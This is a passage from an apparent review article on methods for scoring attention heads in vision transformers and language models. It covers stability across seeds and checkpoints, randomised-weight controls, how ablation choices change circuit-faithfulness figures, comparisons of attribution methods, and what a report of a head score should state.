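Some of this instability comes from the estimator. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a different estimator found circuits that were at least as stable under resampling and about as faithful. But it also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, which no estimator can fix. Similarly, a ViT might depend on different heads for a photograph of a dog's face and one of a dog running in the distance.

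Rankings can also agree mostly at the top. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads in VideoMAE V2 separately for two tasks. The two rankings were only weakly correlated, but 34 heads were in the top quarter of both, compared with 24 expected by chance. In V-JEPA, the two rankings shared 57 of their top 96 heads.

Repeating an analysis with new random seeds is informative only if the seeds change something relevant. Li, Khargonekar and Shen selected identical heads with all five seeds for three of their four symbol orderings, but they note that this doesn't test stability over new prompts, because the prompts were the same each time. For the randomly ordered prompts, they list sets of six to eight heads from three seeds. The two least similar sets shared five of the nine distinct heads they contained between them.

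Researchers can also compare heads across checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different points in training. Pinier and colleagues followed a fixed group of novelty-like heads through 19 checkpoints of a small language model and found that their attention gradually approached its final pattern. Individual heads can be followed this way within one training run, but two separately trained ViTs are harder to compare because head 3 in one has no particular relation to head 3 in the other.

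However, a score can be consistent without being accurate. Scoring each head by its number within the layer would give the same result for every image, seed and checkpoint, but it wouldn't measure how much the head contributes to a prediction.

### Randomised weights

A further test is to replace the trained weights with random ones and score the heads again. If a conclusion still holds, it can't be about anything the network learned. Méloux and colleagues call the general problem "dead salmon" artefacts, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Published examples of this test on head scores are hard to find, even though it takes little compute.

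Heads with random weights still write vectors to the residual stream, and these contribute to the random logits, so a non-zero direct share in a random network is correct. The test is more useful for claims built on the scores. For example, if people could find equally convincing names for the heads of a random network, or if the same layers always scored highest, the original finding would be doubtful. Passing the test shows only that training affects the result, which is also true of many bad scores.

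### Why tests on pixels do not test head scores

Insertion and deletion tests change the image, which changes the input to every head at once. They can show that a heat map ranks the right patches first, but not which head was responsible. Suppose two heads have identical attention maps and a method combines them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the weights gives the same heat map and test result, even if one head adds 2 to the logit and the other adds nothing.

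Conversely, a method can score every head correctly and still produce a poor map, because by the late layers a token no longer represents only its own patch. Even a perfect version of Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark for pixel scores would therefore not show whether a method's head scores are correct.

### How the ablation method changes the result

The tests that intervene on heads have a weakness of their own, which is that the outcome depends on details of the intervention. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this matters for circuits in language models. The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it and reports what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers remains. They identify six choices behind such a test:

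- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to replace a unit's whole output or only what one later unit reads from it
- what to put in its place
- whether to do this at all tokens or only some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they reviewed used seven different combinations.

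For the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to pick the correct one of two names, the original test gave 87 per cent. Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs gave much higher figures, in one version well over 100 per cent. Resampling gave lower figures than using the mean. Ablating at every token also lowered the figures. The example network shows why the choice between outputs and connections matters. Removing head A's whole output leaves the logit at 4, or 100 per cent. Cutting only A's connection to the final sum, while B still reads A's real output, leaves 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, or 50 per cent.

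The order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two images, and the circuit alone has 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.3 / 4.1, or about 80 per cent. Taking each image's percentage first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average about 188. Miller and colleagues also found that the real circuit scored higher when they took the percentages first, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The average can therefore be 87 per cent even if the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

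Miller and colleagues argue that there need not be a single right choice among these methods. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a program generated its weights. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, while resampling it from another input leaves it intact. Whether the connection belongs in the "true" circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. ViTs have the same ambiguity, since their position embeddings are the same for every image.

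Some results hold at least partly whichever replacement is used. Li, Khargonekar and Shen tried eight kinds of replacement on their selected heads, and each reduced the effect of the symbol count by at least 52 per cent. In each of the four orderings, though, at least one replacement fell short of the 85 per cent standard they had set.

### Comparisons of methods on the same network

Few studies directly compare head scores in image ViTs. Li and colleagues removed single heads from ViTs and compared four measures, but all four measure the effect of the same removal. Shah and colleagues compared five ways of predicting the effect of joint removals in an ImageNet ViT, but the removed parts were rows of weights, not heads. It would be very useful to score the same heads of one image classifier by direct share, ablation, gradient and Shapley value, but a study that does this is hard to find.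 Most of the evidence therefore comes from language models.

Pinier and colleagues compared a gradient estimate with real patching for all 5,120 heads of their model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.983 and shared 19 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, probably because most heads have effects so close to zero that small errors reorder them. This suggests that a gradient score works well for finding the few most important heads but poorly for deciding which of the others to prune.

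*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two attribution methods picked out overlapping heads for spatial features in a vision-language model. Such agreement is less reassuring if both methods rely on the same approximation, because they can then make the same mistakes.

### Whether a head is the right unit

All of these tests depend on the assumption that scoring a head makes sense. If each head handles several concepts, as Bu and Gandelsman argue, opposite contributions can cancel out in a single score. For example, a head that adds 2 to "dog" because of fur and subtracts 2 because of a saddle has a direct share of 0.

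A score for a whole head also doesn't separate the head's two functions, selecting which tokens to read and writing something based on them. Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested these separately for one head whose removal had eliminated about 91 per cent of the symbol-count effect in one ordering. Patching only what the head wrote recovered the effect with a score of 0.88 out of 1, while patching only its attention scored 0.35. In another ordering, with other heads, patching what they wrote scored 0.61 and patching their attention scored 0.72, so both functions mattered.

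A concept can also be spread over many heads, as object names are in Kim and colleagues' vision-language models. A single head is then too small a unit for attribution.

The main reply is that heads are practical to study. Pinier and colleagues call them a "tractable unit" because researchers can record a head's output, compare it with other data, and remove or patch it. Earlier research has also identified the roles of some heads, so new scores can be compared with those findings. Smaller units can mix concepts too, as some of Bu and Gandelsman's neuron-head pairs do. These are good reasons to experiment on heads, but they are not evidence that the network's own concepts are divided by head.

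### What a report of a score should state

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their ablation procedure precisely. For a head or skip connection in a ViT, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Unit:** which heads, and whether the change applies to all tokens or only the class token. For a skip connection, whether the score comes from cutting it, deleting the layer it bypasses or comparing the sizes of the two signals.
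- **Output measured:** one class's logit, the difference between two logits, a probability or accuracy.
- **Replacement value:** zero, a mean, another image's output or a trained constant, and which images supplied it.
- **Later layers:** whether they recompute, and whether the normalisation scale stays fixed.
- **Data:** one image or a dataset, and for a dataset the spread, the order of averaging and the overlap between rankings from resampled images.
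- **Controls:** how many random sets, whether they match the layers, and whether the test images are separate from those used to choose the heads.

For head A, the core of such a statement would be: "On one image, setting head A's output to zero left the class's logit at 4 when head B's output was recomputed, but lowered the logit to 2 when head B's output was held fixed."
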